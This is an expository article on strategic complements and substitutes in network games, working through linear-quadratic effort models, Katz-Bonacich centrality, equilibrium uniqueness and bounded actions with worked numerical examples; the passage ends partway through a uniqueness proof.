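# Strategic complementarities in network games

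## What strategic complementarity means when agents are linked

In game theory, strategic complementarity means that an agent gains more from raising her own action when others raise theirs. A student may get more out of an extra hour of study if her friends are studying too, and a depositor has more reason to empty her account once other depositors have begun to empty theirs. Often the agent responds to a few particular people, such as friends, colleagues or trading partners, and they respond in turn to people she may never have met. Economists model such situations as network games, specifying who is connected to whom and working out from that what each person will do.

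### Agents, links and payoffs

A game has agents (also called players), a set of actions each agent can choose from, and a payoff for each agent, which is a number that measures how well she does given her own action and the others'. In a network game, as Jackson and Zenou (2012) describe it in *Games on Networks*, her payoff depends directly only on her own action and those of her neighbours, the agents she is linked to. The links are usually written as a network matrix G, whose entry for agents i and j is the strength of the link between them, or zero if they have none. Agents who are not linked can still affect each other indirectly. If Vera works with Tom and Tom works with Ruth, Vera's hours do not enter Ruth's payoff, but they affect how long Tom works, and Tom's hours do enter it.

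Suppose Ruth and Tom are writing a paper together. An hour of Ruth's work is worth more when Tom has put in more time, because there is a draft to correct and there are results to write up. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, also use the example of a collaborative project, and attribute the effect to synergies between the partners. For example, suppose that when Ruth works *a* hours a week and Tom works *b*, her payoff is 4a − ½a² + ½ab, a form economists call linear-quadratic. Tom's payoff is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. The first term is the benefit of Ruth's hours on their own. The second is the burden of the work, which grows faster the more she works, and the third is what she gains from working with Tom.

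Ruth's best response is the number of hours that gives her the highest payoff, given what Tom does. If Tom works 4 hours, she gets 17.5 from working 5, 18 from working 6 and 17.5 from working 7, so her best response is 6. But if Ruth works 6 hours, Tom's best response is 7, so he would change his hours. If both work 8 hours, each gets 32 and would get 31.5 by working an hour more or less while the other's hours stayed the same, so neither has a reason to change. When each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, the set of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing alone, so Ruth and Tom might both do better if they changed their hours together.

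Other choices are yes or no. Suppose Ruth, who has three friends, is deciding whether to join a messaging system. Signing up and learning to use it costs her 3, and she gains 2 for each friend who uses it. If she stays out, she gets 0 whatever they do. If one friend uses the system, joining would give her −1, so her best response is to stay out. If two do, joining would give her 1, so she joins.

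### Two tests for complements

Actions are strategic complements when an increase in one agent's action raises another's marginal return to her own action, the extra payoff she gets from doing a little more. They are strategic substitutes when the increase lowers that return.

When choices vary smoothly, as hours do, derivatives show whether they are complements. The derivative of Ruth's payoff with respect to her own hours, a, is her marginal return, 4 − a + ½b, where b is Tom's hours. The derivative of her marginal return with respect to b is ½. This is the cross-derivative, and because it is positive, Tom's hours are a complement to Ruth's. If she works 5 hours and he works 2, her marginal return is zero and she does not want to change her hours. If he works 4, her marginal return is 1 and she wants to work more. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium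 in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, require the cross-derivative to be zero or more for every agent and each of her opponents. On a network, it is zero between agents who have no link.

The condition does not restrict how an agent's marginal return changes with her own action. Ruth's marginal return falls by 1 for every hour she adds, because she gets tired, but her hours and Tom's are still complements.

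Derivatives are no help when the choice is whether to join a messaging system. The general definition compares differences instead, and economists call the property increasing differences. Take any two actions of Ruth's, a higher one a and a lower one a′, and any two levels of what her neighbours do, a higher one b and a lower one b′. Actions are complements if

u(a, b) − u(a′, b) ≥ u(a, b′) − u(a′, b′),

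where u is Ruth's payoff. In words, she gains at least as much by switching from the lower action to the higher one when her neighbours do more. For the messaging system there is only one switch to consider, from staying out to joining. It brings her −3 if no friend has joined, −1 if one has, then 1, then 3. The gain goes up by 2 with every friend, so the choices are complements. The same test works for the co-authors. Going from 4 hours to 5 brings Ruth an extra 0.5 when Tom works 2 hours and an extra 1.5 when he works 4.

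Milgrom and Roberts say that the return to joining a communication system "often" rises with the number of users, but it can also fall. If Ruth's friends passed on to her every message they received, she would need the system less as more of them joined.

Jackson and Zenou illustrate a best-shot game with a book that friends can lend each other. Reading the book is worth 1 to each person, and buying it costs less than 1, say 0.4. A buyer therefore gets 0.6, while someone who doesn't buy gets 1 if at least one friend has a copy to lend and 0 otherwise. Compared with not buying, buying brings Ruth 0.6 when no friend owns the book and −0.4 when one does. Her friend's purchase lowers her return to buying by 1, so the two purchases are strategic substitutes.

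| Friends who have said yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's gain from joining the messaging system | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ruth's gain from buying the book | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Once one of Ruth's friends has the book, a second or third copy among them makes no further difference to her. The definition of substitutes allows for this, because it requires only that the gain never rise as more friends buy. For the same reason, a game in which nobody affects anybody else's incentives counts as both complements and substitutes. Jackson and Zenou reserve the word "strictly" for games in which every rise in a neighbour's action changes the gain. Equilibrium behaviour is quite different under substitutes and complements. If Ruth has three friends who have no other friends, there are two equilibria for the book. Either Ruth buys it and lends it to all three, or each of the three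 buys a copy and Ruth borrows one. In both equilibria no two buyers are friends, whereas users of the messaging system want to be friends with other users.

When actions are complements, an agent's best response never falls as her neighbours do more. Ruth's best response is 4 + ½b hours, where b is Tom's hours, so she works one more hour for every two he adds. Some economists take this as the definition. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, for example, first describe strategic complementarity as the case in which an increase in one player's strategy raises the other's optimal strategy, and then define it formally by the cross-derivative of the payoff function. The two are equivalent in their smooth model, but in general the payoff condition is more demanding, because it depends on the scale on which the modeller measures payoffs.

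Suppose a firm in a patent race earns 10 if it spends little and 20 if it spends a lot when its rival is timid, but 2 and 8 when its rival is aggressive. The gain from spending a lot falls from 10 to 6 when the rival is aggressive, so increasing differences fail. If payoffs are measured in logarithms, the gain depends on the ratio of the two payoffs, which rises from 2 to 4, so increasing differences hold. The firm ranks its own options the same way on either scale, so its best responses are the same. Milgrom and Roberts apply this transformation to a well-known model of patent races, which fails the condition in its original form but meets it in logarithms, and they carry their results over to the original game.

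### Affecting a payoff and affecting an incentive

Economists call the effect of one agent's action on another's payoff an externality, or a spillover. It is easy to confuse with the effect on the other's incentives. Whether Tom's extra hour leaves Ruth better off is a separate question from whether it makes her own next hour more worthwhile. For example, when a friend buys a copy of the book that Ruth can read for free, she is better off but no longer has a reason to buy one herself.

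Spillovers and strategic complementarity are different derivatives. Cooper and John define spillovers by how an agent's payoff changes with the others' action, and strategic complementarity by how her *marginal* payoff changes with it. Any part of Ruth's payoff that depends only on Tom's hours therefore affects spillovers but not complementarity. Suppose Tom is bad-tempered when he works, and his temper lowers Ruth's payoff by 3 for each hour he works. Her payoff becomes 4a − ½a² + ½ab − 3b, where a is her hours and b is his, but her marginal payoff is still 4 − a + ½b. If she is working 5 hours, another hour from Tom leaves her half a point worse off but gives her the same incentive as before to work longer. In *Games on Endogenous Networks*, a study of people who choose their partners as well as their effort, Sadler and Golub (2021) therefore warn that their definition of spillovers concerns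 levels of utility and is distinct from complements or substitutes in actions.

### Where the terms and the mathematics come from

The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from the study of oligopoly, markets in which a few firms respond to one another. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer asked how a firm's move in one market could help or hurt it in another. The move changes the firm's costs in the second market, and its competitors there adjust. Whether their adjustment helps the firm depends on how more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a larger quantity, affects the other firms' marginal profitability. Bulow and colleagues used "strategic complements" for the case where it rises and "strategic substitutes" for the case where it falls.

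Textbook examples follow a rule of thumb that pairs strategic complements with price competition and strategic substitutes with quantity competition. Bulow and colleagues pointed out that either kind of competition can produce either case, depending on demand. For example, firms that compete in quantities face strategic complements when the elasticity of demand is constant.

Donald Topkis worked out the mathematics of strategic complementarity in two papers of 1978 and 1979, before the current terms existed, under the name of supermodularity. Xavier Vives brought it into economics from 1985 on. Milgrom and Roberts then showed that it applied to many cases, including bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology. They also proved that agents end up between the smallest and the largest Nash equilibrium, whether they reason their way to a decision or learn from what others did before.

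Topkis showed that such equilibria exist, and the reason is easy to see when each agent has a finite number of actions. If everyone starts at her lowest action and then switches to her best response (the lowest one, if she has several), nobody can move down. Some agents move up, and because actions are complements, best responses in the next round can only stay the same or rise. The process must stop because the number of actions is finite, and where it stops everyone is playing a best response. The same procedure from the top down finds the largest equilibrium. With substitutes, the argument fails in the second round, because one agent's increase lowers another's best response, which may raise the first agent's again, and the adjustment can cycle.

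### When a change of labels turns one into the other

These definitions assume that actions have an order, with joining above staying out and eight hours above seven. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that one can also see the order as the modeller's choice. When two firms compete in quantities and each firm's output reduces the other's marginal revenue, their outputs are substitutes. Reversing the scale for one firm, so that a smaller output counts as a higher action, turns the game into one of complements. Milgrom and Roberts give a less artificial example. Their model of an arms race over several years has complements if one orders each country's plans by the stock of weapons it holds in each year, but not if one orders them by how much the country adds each year.

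With two agents, reversing the order of one agent's actions turns strategic substitutes into complements. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) identifies the networks of more than two agents for which such a reversal works. It considers games in which each agent has two actions and neighbours can affect an agent's payoff in any way, not necessarily additively. A relabelling swaps the names of the two actions for some of the agents, so that for them "yes" becomes the lower action and "no" the higher one.

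In the book example, Ruth gains less from buying if Tom buys. If we swap Tom's labels, so that not buying becomes his higher action, Ruth gains more from her higher action when he takes his, because her gain from buying is −0.4 when he buys and 0.6 when he does not. The same holds for Tom, who by not buying loses 0.6 if Ruth has no copy and gains 0.4 if she has one. The swap has turned the link from substitutes into complements, and swapping Ruth's labels as well turns it back. A link therefore changes type if exactly one of its two agents has swapped labels, so converting the whole game means finding a set of agents to swap that includes exactly one end of every link.

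Such a set exists only if the agents split into two groups with no links within either group. A network of this kind is called bipartite. Buyers and sellers form one, and so do workers and firms. Ruth and three friends who do not know one another also form one, and swapping Ruth's labels alone changes all three links. If Ruth, Tom and Vera are all friends with each other, no such set exists, because swapping one agent's labels leaves the link between the other two unchanged, and swapping two agents' labels leaves the link between those two unchanged. The same problem arises in any ring with an odd number of agents, and a network without such a ring is bipartite. By Neary's theorem, relabelling converts complements into substitutes, or the reverse, exactly when the network is bipartite.

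Relabelling doesn't change anyone's options, payoffs or best responses, so each equilibrium of the relabelled game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original. Therefore, by Topkis's result, every yes-or-no game of substitutes on a bipartite network has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Neary also proves that on any network that isn't bipartite, some game of substitutes has no such equilibrium.

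Suppose three agents are linked in a triangle, and acting is worth 1.5 to each, minus 2 if the agent before her in the ring acts and minus 1 if the agent after her does. Each agent then wants to do the opposite of the one before her, whatever the third does. Three agents in a ring cannot all do this, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. This result depends on the choice of payoffs. The book game on the same triangle has an equilibrium in which one friend buys and the other two borrow, so a game of substitutes on an odd ring can still have an equilibrium.

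Whether actions count as complements depends partly on how the modeller orders them. Vives and Vravosinos note that a researcher who could pick the order after finding the equilibria could present most games as games of complementarities, though they add that this is of little practical use. For hours of work or joining a messaging system, nearly everyone would rank more above less, and under that order, calling the actions complements is a substantive claim about people. But two co-authors form a bipartite network, and Neary's argument extends to any actions that can be ranked from low to high. If we record Tom's week by the hours he takes off, Ruth's working hours and his free hours are substitutes, though both of them behave exactly as before. Once Vera joins the paper and works with both of them, no choice of whose hours to count as work and whose to count as time off will make all three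 links substitutes.

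## How effort feeds back through a pair and through a network

Ruth and Tom's paper is a small case of the linear-quadratic game, which Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, solved for any number of people and any pattern of links. Each agent i chooses an effort a_i of zero or more, and her payoff is

u_i = αa_i − ½a_i² + φ Σ_j g_ij a_i a_j.

The number α is her standalone return, the value of her first bit of effort if none of her neighbours makes any. The second term is again the cost of effort, and the third now includes all her neighbours. In the simplest version, g_ij is 1 for a link and 0 otherwise, so one more unit of effort from any neighbour adds φ to her marginal return. In Ruth and Tom's case, α was 4 and φ was ½.

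Writing the cost of effort as ½a² is only a choice of units. If the cost were ½βa², we could divide the whole payoff by β without changing anyone's best response, and α/β and φ/β would replace α and φ. So φ measures how strong the links are relative to how quickly the marginal cost of a person's own effort rises. Everyone has the same α and φ for now, so any difference in what people do comes from where they are in the network.

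Agent i's marginal return is α − a_i + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j. Setting it to zero gives her best response:

a_i = α + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j.

Each player's best response is to exert effort equal to α plus φ times her neighbours' total effort. This is never less than α, so every player exerts some effort. In equilibrium, this condition holds for all players at once.

### A pair

Suppose two linked people each have α = 1 and φ = 0.25. Alone, each would choose an effort of 1. If both start at 1, each one's best response to the other is 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The best response to 1.25 is 1.3125, and the best response to that is 1.328. Each round adds a quarter of what the previous round added, and the efforts settle at 1.333. Two people in the same position choose the same effort a, so this value can also be found directly from a = 1 + 0.25a, which gives a = 1/0.75. In symbols, each chooses α/(1 − φ).

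Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, shows that this back-and-forth ends at the same point wherever it starts. If both begin at 5, they go to 2.25, then 1.56, then 1.39. The game itself has no rounds, since both people choose once and at the same time, but the rounds help explain where 1.333 comes from. Ruth does 1 because of her own standalone return. She adds 0.25 because Tom has a standalone return too, and another 0.0625 because Tom does more in response to her standalone return. The next piece, 0.0156, is her response to Tom's response to her response to him. The pieces are 1, φ, φ², φ³ and so on, and they add up to 1/(1 − φ).

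Jackson and Zenou call this factor the social multiplier. Raising both partners' standalone returns by 1 would lead each to do 1 more if she ignored the other, but in equilibrium each does 1.333 more. For Ruth and Tom's paper, φ is ½ and the multiplier is 2, so they worked 8 hours each when either would have worked 4 alone.

The multiplier applies to a change that both partners share. If only Ruth's standalone return rises by 1, her effort rises by 1/(1 − φ²), or 1.067 with φ = 0.25, and Tom's rises by 0.267. The increases again total 1.333, but most of that is Ruth's, and only 0.067 of her increase comes from feedback.

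The distinction matters when economists try to measure the multiplier. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, define it as the ratio of a regression coefficient from comparing groups, for example how much more crime there is in places with more young men, to the coefficient from comparing individuals. In a pair with φ = 0.25, the group coefficient would be 1.333 times the direct effect and the individual coefficient 1.067 times. The measured multiplier is therefore 1.25, lower than 1.333 because the comparison of individuals already includes the part of Ruth's effort that comes back to her through Tom. In a larger group, where each person responds to the average of the others, less of her effort comes back to her. The ratio for a group of N people is (N − 1 + φ)/((N − 1)(1 − φ) + φ), which is 1.32 for eight people with φ = 0.25 and tends to 1/(1 − φ) as N grows.

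Glaeser and colleagues add that large multipliers require strong responses. If a person's action rises by less than a third of any rise in her neighbours' average, the multiplier stays below 1.5. They also consider a case without feedback, where a person responds to her neighbours' characteristics, such as their schooling, and not to their actions. Tom's extra effort then doesn't change Ruth's, so the chain stops after one step and the multiplier in a large group is 1 + φ. With φ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5, compared with 2 when people respond to each other's actions.

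The size of the groups that a researcher compares also affects the estimated multiplier, because the comparison misses influence that crosses group borders. For membership of social groups among Dartmouth students, Glaeser and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.4 on floors of eight people and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. They interpret this as a sign that the influence is weak but fades very slowly with social distance.

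### A line of three

Suppose Tom now works with both Ruth and Vera, who do not work with each other, so the network is a line with Tom in the middle. With α = 1 and φ = 0.25 again, Ruth's and Vera's efforts are each 1 plus 0.25 times Tom's, and Tom's effort is 1 plus 0.25 times the sum of theirs. The solution is 1.714 for Tom and 1.429 each for Ruth and Vera.

Tom does the most because he has two partners. Ruth still has one partner, as she did in the pair, but her effort has risen from 1.333 to 1.429. She does more because Tom does more now that he also has Vera as a partner.

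To handle networks of any shape, write everyone's effort as a column of numbers a, and let **1** be a column of ones. All the best responses together are a = α**1** + φGa, where G is the network matrix. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column as it is, this is the same as (I − φG)a = α**1**, so the equilibrium is

a* = α(I − φG)⁻¹**1** = α(**1** + φG**1** + φ²G²**1** + φ³G³**1** + …).

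The sum on the right is the matrix form of the series from the pair. Multiplying a column of ones by G counts each person's neighbours. Multiplying by G again adds up the neighbours' counts, which gives the number of two-step walks that start at each person. A walk is a route along the links that can turn back and reuse a link. Each term therefore counts walks one step longer than those in the term before, and the weight on each walk shrinks by another factor of φ.

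On the line, Tom has two walks of one step, to Ruth and to Vera, and two walks of two steps, to each of them and back. Ruth has one walk of one step, to Tom, and two of two steps, one back to herself and one on to Vera. Vera's standalone return affects Ruth's effort through this last walk.

| Steps in the walk | Walks from Tom | Adds to Tom's effort | Walks from Ruth | Adds to Ruth's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
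| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0156 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| All lengths | | 1.714 | | 1.429 |

This count is now called Katz-Bonacich centrality, after Katz, who proposed an early version in 1953 as a measure of status, and Bonacich, who developed it in 1987 as a measure of power or influence. Sociology had many other measures of centrality and no agreed way to choose between them, and Ballester and colleagues presented their result partly as a reason to choose this one. When people have linear-quadratic payoffs, each person's equilibrium effort is α times her Katz-Bonacich centrality. Sociologists had to choose the rate at which longer walks lose weight, but in this game it is the complementarity strength φ.

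A person's centrality depends on her neighbours' connections as well as on how many neighbours she has. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) use the example of five people in a line with φ = 0.3, whose efforts are 1.66, 2.19, 2.32, 2.19 and 1.66. The three interior people have two neighbours each, but the middle one exerts the most effort because each of her neighbours has another neighbour to respond to.

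Equilibrium effort also determines each person's payoff. In equilibrium the bracket in a_i(α + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j) − ½a_i² equals a_i, so the payoff is ½a_i². Tom gets 1.47 and Ruth and Vera get 1.02 each, while someone working alone gets 0.5. Payoffs rise with the square of centrality, which gives people a motive to become central. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (2026) gives this motive as one reason to study which networks emerge when people form links to improve their position. The analysis so far has treated the links as given.

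### When people have different standalone returns

When people's standalone returns differ, a column of their individual α values replaces the column of ones in the formula, and each walk is weighted by the α of the person it ends at. If Ruth's α is 2 and the others' is still 1, Ruth's effort is 2.5, Tom's is 2 and Vera's is 1.5. Ruth now works harder than Tom although he is more central, so a researcher cannot tell from high effort alone whether someone is well placed in the network or just keen.

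Ruth's extra unit of α raised her own effort by 1.071, Tom's by 0.286 and Vera's by 0.071. These increases are the weighted counts of walks from each of them to Ruth. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2021) states that a change in one person's standalone return changes everyone else's effort in proportion to the weighted count of walks between them, and changes total effort in proportion to that person's centrality. Here the three increases add up to 1.429, which is Ruth's centrality. If Tom had received the extra unit instead, total effort would have risen by 1.714.

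A network that Bramoullé and Kranton use shows how far such a change spreads. It has two communities joined by one link, and φ = 0.25. The numbers they report fit two groups of four, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it. The two people who connect the groups each exert 6.67 units of effort, and the other six exert 5.33 each. If the standalone return of one of those six rises by 1, her effort rises by 1.68. The effort of her group-mate with the outside link rises by 0.95, and that of her other two group-mates by 0.88 each. In the other group, effort rises by 0.38 for the person with the outside link and by 0.19 for each of the other three. Total effort rises by 5.33, and her own increase is only about a third of that.

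### Where the feedback stops settling down

All of this assumes that the series converges, which it does not on the line when φ = 0.8. Starting from 1 each, Tom's effort rises to 2.6, then 3.88, then 5.93, and the others' efforts rise too, without ever settling. The formula still gives −9.3 for Tom, but effort cannot be negative, so there is no equilibrium. A pair with φ = 0.8 does have an equilibrium, at 5 each.

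In the table of walks, the number of walks from Tom on the line goes 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8. It doubles every two steps, an average factor of √2 per step. Each step also multiplies a walk's contribution by φ, so the terms of the series shrink only if √2·φ < 1, or φ < 0.707. In the pair there is one walk of each length, so the terms shrink for any φ below 1.

In a general network, the factor by which long walks multiply per step is the spectral radius μ₁, the largest eigenvalue of G, so a finite equilibrium requires φμ₁ < 1. If everyone has d neighbours, μ₁ is d. If people have very different numbers of neighbours, the average is a poor guide. In a ring, everyone has 2 friends, and any φ below 0.5 is safe. In a star where one person has 100 friends who have no other friends, the average is just under 2, but μ₁ is √100 = 10, so φ must stay below 0.1. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026),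 which simulates people who post more when their friends post, makes the same point about social networks in general. One user with very many friends is enough to lower the limit, so a peer effect that looks safe from the average can make posting grow without bound.

Ballester and colleagues also give a rougher test that doesn't require computing eigenvalues. In a connected network, it is enough if φ times √(2L + n − 1) is below 1, where L is the number of links and n the number of people. On the line, this cautious test allows φ up to about 0.41.

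### Why there is only one equilibrium

Under the same condition the equilibrium is unique. Jackson and Zenou prove this with a potential function, a single function of everybody's efforts which, whenever one person alone changes her effort, changes by exactly as much as her payoff does. For the pair, with efforts a and b and α = 1, it is

P = a + b − ½a² − ½b² + φab.

P differs from Ruth's payoff only by b − ½b², which depends on Tom's effort alone, so a change in her effort changes P and her payoff by the same amount. The same holds for Tom. It is as if the two of them were climbing one hill, with Ruth able to move only east or west and Tom only north or south. In a larger network, P is the sum of everyone's standalone benefits minus their costs, plus, for each link, φ times the product of the efforts of the two people it connects.

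At a Nash equilibrium no player can get higher by moving in her own direction, so the hill is flat there. If the hill is a dome, curving downwards in every direction, its only flat point is the top, so there is only one equilibrium.

The hill is a dome if it curves down in every direction. If everyone's effort changes at once, by amounts v₁, v₂ and so on, the costs bend the hill down in proportion to Σ v_i², and the links bend it up in proportion to φ Σ g_ij v_i v_j, summed over all i and j. The ratio of Σ g_ij v_i v_j to Σ v_i² is at most μ₁, and it equals μ₁ in one direction. On the line, that is the direction where Tom moves √2 steps for every step that Ruth and Vera each take. So the hill curves down in every direction exactly when φμ₁ < 1. If φμ₁ > 1, the hill rises forever in a direction where everyone does more together.

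The sum of the payoffs counts each link's product twice, once for each partner, whereas P counts it once. The efforts that maximize P therefore generally don't maximize the group's total payoff.

The argument works only if links are equally strong in both directions, a condition that Ballester and colleagues' own proof doesn't require. They invert the matrix to find the only possible equilibrium in which everyone is active, then rule out any equilibrium in which someone does nothing. Their result therefore also covers networks in which Ruth cares more about Tom's work than he cares about hers.

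These results depend largely on best responses being linear. Glaeser and Scheinkman find in *Non-Market Interactions* that multiple equilibria can exist only if interactions are sufficiently non-linear, and that strategic complementarities are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Ballester and colleagues note that when payoffs are smooth but not quadratic, centrality still gives a first approximation to effort at an equilibrium where everyone is active, if link strengths are measured at that equilibrium.

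### What blows up near the limit

| φ | Each person in a pair | Ruth or Vera on the line | Tom on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.71 | 7.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 85 | 120 |

Between φ = 0.6 and φ = 0.7, effort in the pair rises by about a third, while effort on the line rises about fifteenfold. Going from 0.7 to 0.705 more than triples effort on the line again. Ballester and colleagues give a less extreme example, a network of eleven people where the limit on φ is 0.213. Their centralities are between 1.72 and 1.88 at φ = 0.1, and between 7.78 and 9.17 at φ = 0.2. I would not put much trust in predicted effort levels when φ is estimated with error and the estimate is near the limit.

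As effort levels grow without bound, the ratios between people's efforts settle down. At φ = 0.7 Tom does 120 and Ruth does 85, a ratio of about √2. Golub shows that as φμ₁ approaches 1, efforts become proportional to eigenvector centrality, a measure in which each person's score is proportional to the sum of her neighbours' scores. Differences in standalone returns affect these ratios less and less. With φ = 0.25, doubling Ruth's α put her at 2.5 and Vera at 1.5. With φ = 0.7 the same change puts Ruth at 110.5 and Vera at 109.5, because nearly all of their effort is now a response to other people.

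A ceiling on effort restores an equilibrium, and in practice nobody can work without limit. The unbounded growth in effort also depends on people responding to the sum of their neighbours' efforts. If they respond to the average, so that the best response is α plus φ times the neighbours' average, everyone, including Tom and Ruth, exerts effort α/(1 − φ) in any network where nobody is isolated. The limit on φ is then 1, whatever the network looks like.

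In *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, Golub (2018) describes a version in which each person has an ideal action and wants to match a weighted average of that ideal and her neighbours' actions. Feedback can't make these actions grow without limit, because every action is an average of people's ideals. As the weight on the neighbours approaches 1, everyone's actions approach the same value, and the network only determines whose ideals count most.

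### What a new link adds

If Ruth and Vera also start working together, the line becomes a triangle. With α = 1 and φ = 0.25, each person's effort is now 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and total effort rises from 4.571 to 6. Tom's effort rises from 1.714 to 2 although he has no new partner.

Total effort always goes up when a link appears, as long as φμ₁ stays below 1. In terms of walks this is plain enough, since a new link creates new walks and destroys none. Ballester and colleagues' proof also gives the size of the increase. Write the equilibrium condition for the old network and for the new one, multiply each by the other's efforts, and subtract. Almost everything cancels, and the rise in total effort from linking i and j is

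(φ/α)(a_i′a_j + a_j′a_i),

where a prime marks effort after the link exists. For Ruth and Vera this is 0.25 × (2 × 1.429 + 2 × 1.429) = 1.429, which is the difference between 4.571 and 6. Links between people who already do a lot therefore add more than links between people who do little.

Sun and colleagues prove that any change in links is equivalent to some change in the standalone returns of the people whose links changed. For Ruth, gaining Vera as a partner has the same effect as raising her standalone return by φ times Vera's new effort, which is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the line stays as it was and Ruth and Vera each have an α of 1.5, everyone's equilibrium effort is again 2. The size of the equivalent change depends on the new efforts, so doubling the strength of a link does not simply double its effect.

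A new link also lowers the limit that φ must stay below for an equilibrium to exist. That limit is 1 for a pair, 0.707 for the line and 0.5 for the triangle. With φ = 0.6, three people have an equilibrium on the line but none once Ruth and Vera are linked.

### When everyone also competes with everyone

In many settings, people who help one another also compete with each other and with everyone else. Jackson and Zenou give the example of firms that cut each other's costs by sharing research while all selling in the same market. Another example is crime, where friends make each other's offences easier but everyone competes for the same loot. The model includes this rivalry by subtracting a term from each person's payoff, equal to γ times her own effort times the total effort of everyone, including her. Economists call this effect global congestion, and γ measures its strength.

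If A is total effort, the best response becomes

(1 + γ)a_i = α − γA + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j.

The crowd lowers everyone's standalone return by the same amount, γA, and makes each person's own effort more costly to her. The equation otherwise keeps its form, so efforts are still proportional to Katz-Bonacich centrality, but the discount per step is now φ/(1 + γ). On the line with φ = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the discount is again 0.25. Tom's effort is 0.811 and the other two do 0.676 each, a ratio of 1.2, the same as without congestion at a discount of 0.25. Without congestion, φ = 0.3 would have given efforts of 1.95 and 1.59. Payoffs still rise with the square of centrality, as *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* states for the game without congestion, but they are now multiplied by a common factor that is smaller when the field is more crowded.

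Congestion also dampens feedback. The condition for an equilibrium relaxes to φμ₁ < 1 + γ, so with γ = 0.2 the line has an equilibrium for φ below about 0.849.

The larger change is in how a link affects outsiders. Take three people with no links, φ = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Each exerts effort 0.556. If two of them form a link, their efforts rise to 0.690 each, and the third person's falls to 0.517. The link does not enter her payoff directly, but the pair's extra effort adds to congestion and lowers her return to effort. A new link can therefore reduce someone's effort, which never happens without congestion, so the simple argument from complements no longer works. Total effort still rises, from 1.667 to 1.897 in this case, and Ballester and colleagues prove that it does so in general, using the same cancellation as before.

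In this version, two linked people are complements only if φ is larger than γ, which the game does not require. Ballester and colleagues start from any table of symmetric effects between pairs, positive or negative. They take the most negative entry as the common level of rivalry and define the strength of each link as how far that pair's effect lies above it. Suppose one more unit from a rival lowers a firm's marginal return by 0.2, or by 0.05 if the two firms share research. Then γ is 0.2 and a research link has strength 0.15. All the firms in this industry are strategic substitutes for one another, but each firm's output is still proportional to its centrality in the network of research links.

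Rivalry can also make some people choose zero effort, which could not happen without it because nobody's best response was below α. Suppose γ = 0.2, there are no links, and two people have a standalone return of 1. Each does 0.625, and the crowding term γA is 0.25. A third person with a standalone return of 0.2 does best by doing nothing, because 0.2 is less than 0.25. Jackson and Zenou's condition for an equilibrium in which everyone is active therefore becomes stricter as standalone returns get further apart. The condition is φμ₁ + nγ(ᾱ/α̲ − 1) < 1 + γ, where n is the number of people and ᾱ and α̲ are the highest and lowest standalone returns.

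## What happens when feedback is strong and actions have a ceiling

Once φμ₁ reaches 1, the linear game with positive standalone returns has no finite equilibrium. But real effort has a maximum. As Bramoullé and Kranton point out, a student cannot study more than twenty-four hours a day. In *Network games under strategic complementarities*, Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2014) put an upper limit on everyone's action and worked out which results from the game without limits still hold.

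Call the ceiling L. If the effort Ruth would choose without a ceiling lies above L, the best she can do is stop at L. Her best response is therefore

a_i = min(α + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, L).

Suppose Tom is again between Ruth and Vera on the line, with α = 1, φ = 1 and L = 3. Here φμ₁ is 1.41, so efforts would grow forever without a ceiling. Starting from zero, all three go to 1 in the first round. In the second, Ruth and Vera go to 2 and Tom to 3, and in the third all three are at 3. Without the ceiling, Tom's best response to these efforts would be 7, and Ruth's and Vera's would be 4. Tom's position in the middle no longer makes him work more than Ruth, but his payoff is still higher, 16.5 against 7.5, because he has two partners and she has one.

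If Ruth's standalone return α falls to 0.5, her preferred action falls from 4 to 3.5, but she still does 3 because of the ceiling, so nobody's action changes. She does less only if α falls below zero, and even at α = −0.5, where she does 2.5, Tom and Vera stay at 3.

### Why there is still only one equilibrium

As in Topkis's procedure, repeated best responses that start from zero rise to the smallest equilibrium, and those that start with everyone at the ceiling L fall to the largest. On the line, where L is 3, actions that start at the ceiling stay there because 3 is everyone's best response when the others choose 3. Everyone choosing 3 is therefore the largest equilibrium, and it is also the smallest.

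It isn't obvious that this always happens. When φμ₁ is above 1, the potential function is no longer a dome and can have several peaks inside the box of permitted efforts. Massai, Como and Fagnani (2019) recall in *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* that Ballester and colleagues expected several equilibria when effort is bounded.

To prove that there is only one equilibrium, suppose there were two, a smaller and a larger. Everyone's effort is positive in both, because α is positive, so we can divide each person's effort in the smaller equilibrium by her effort in the larger. Suppose Ruth has the lowest ratio, 60 per cent. Her neighbours' ratios are all at least 60 per cent, so their total effort in the smaller equilibrium is at least 60 per cent of their total in the larger.

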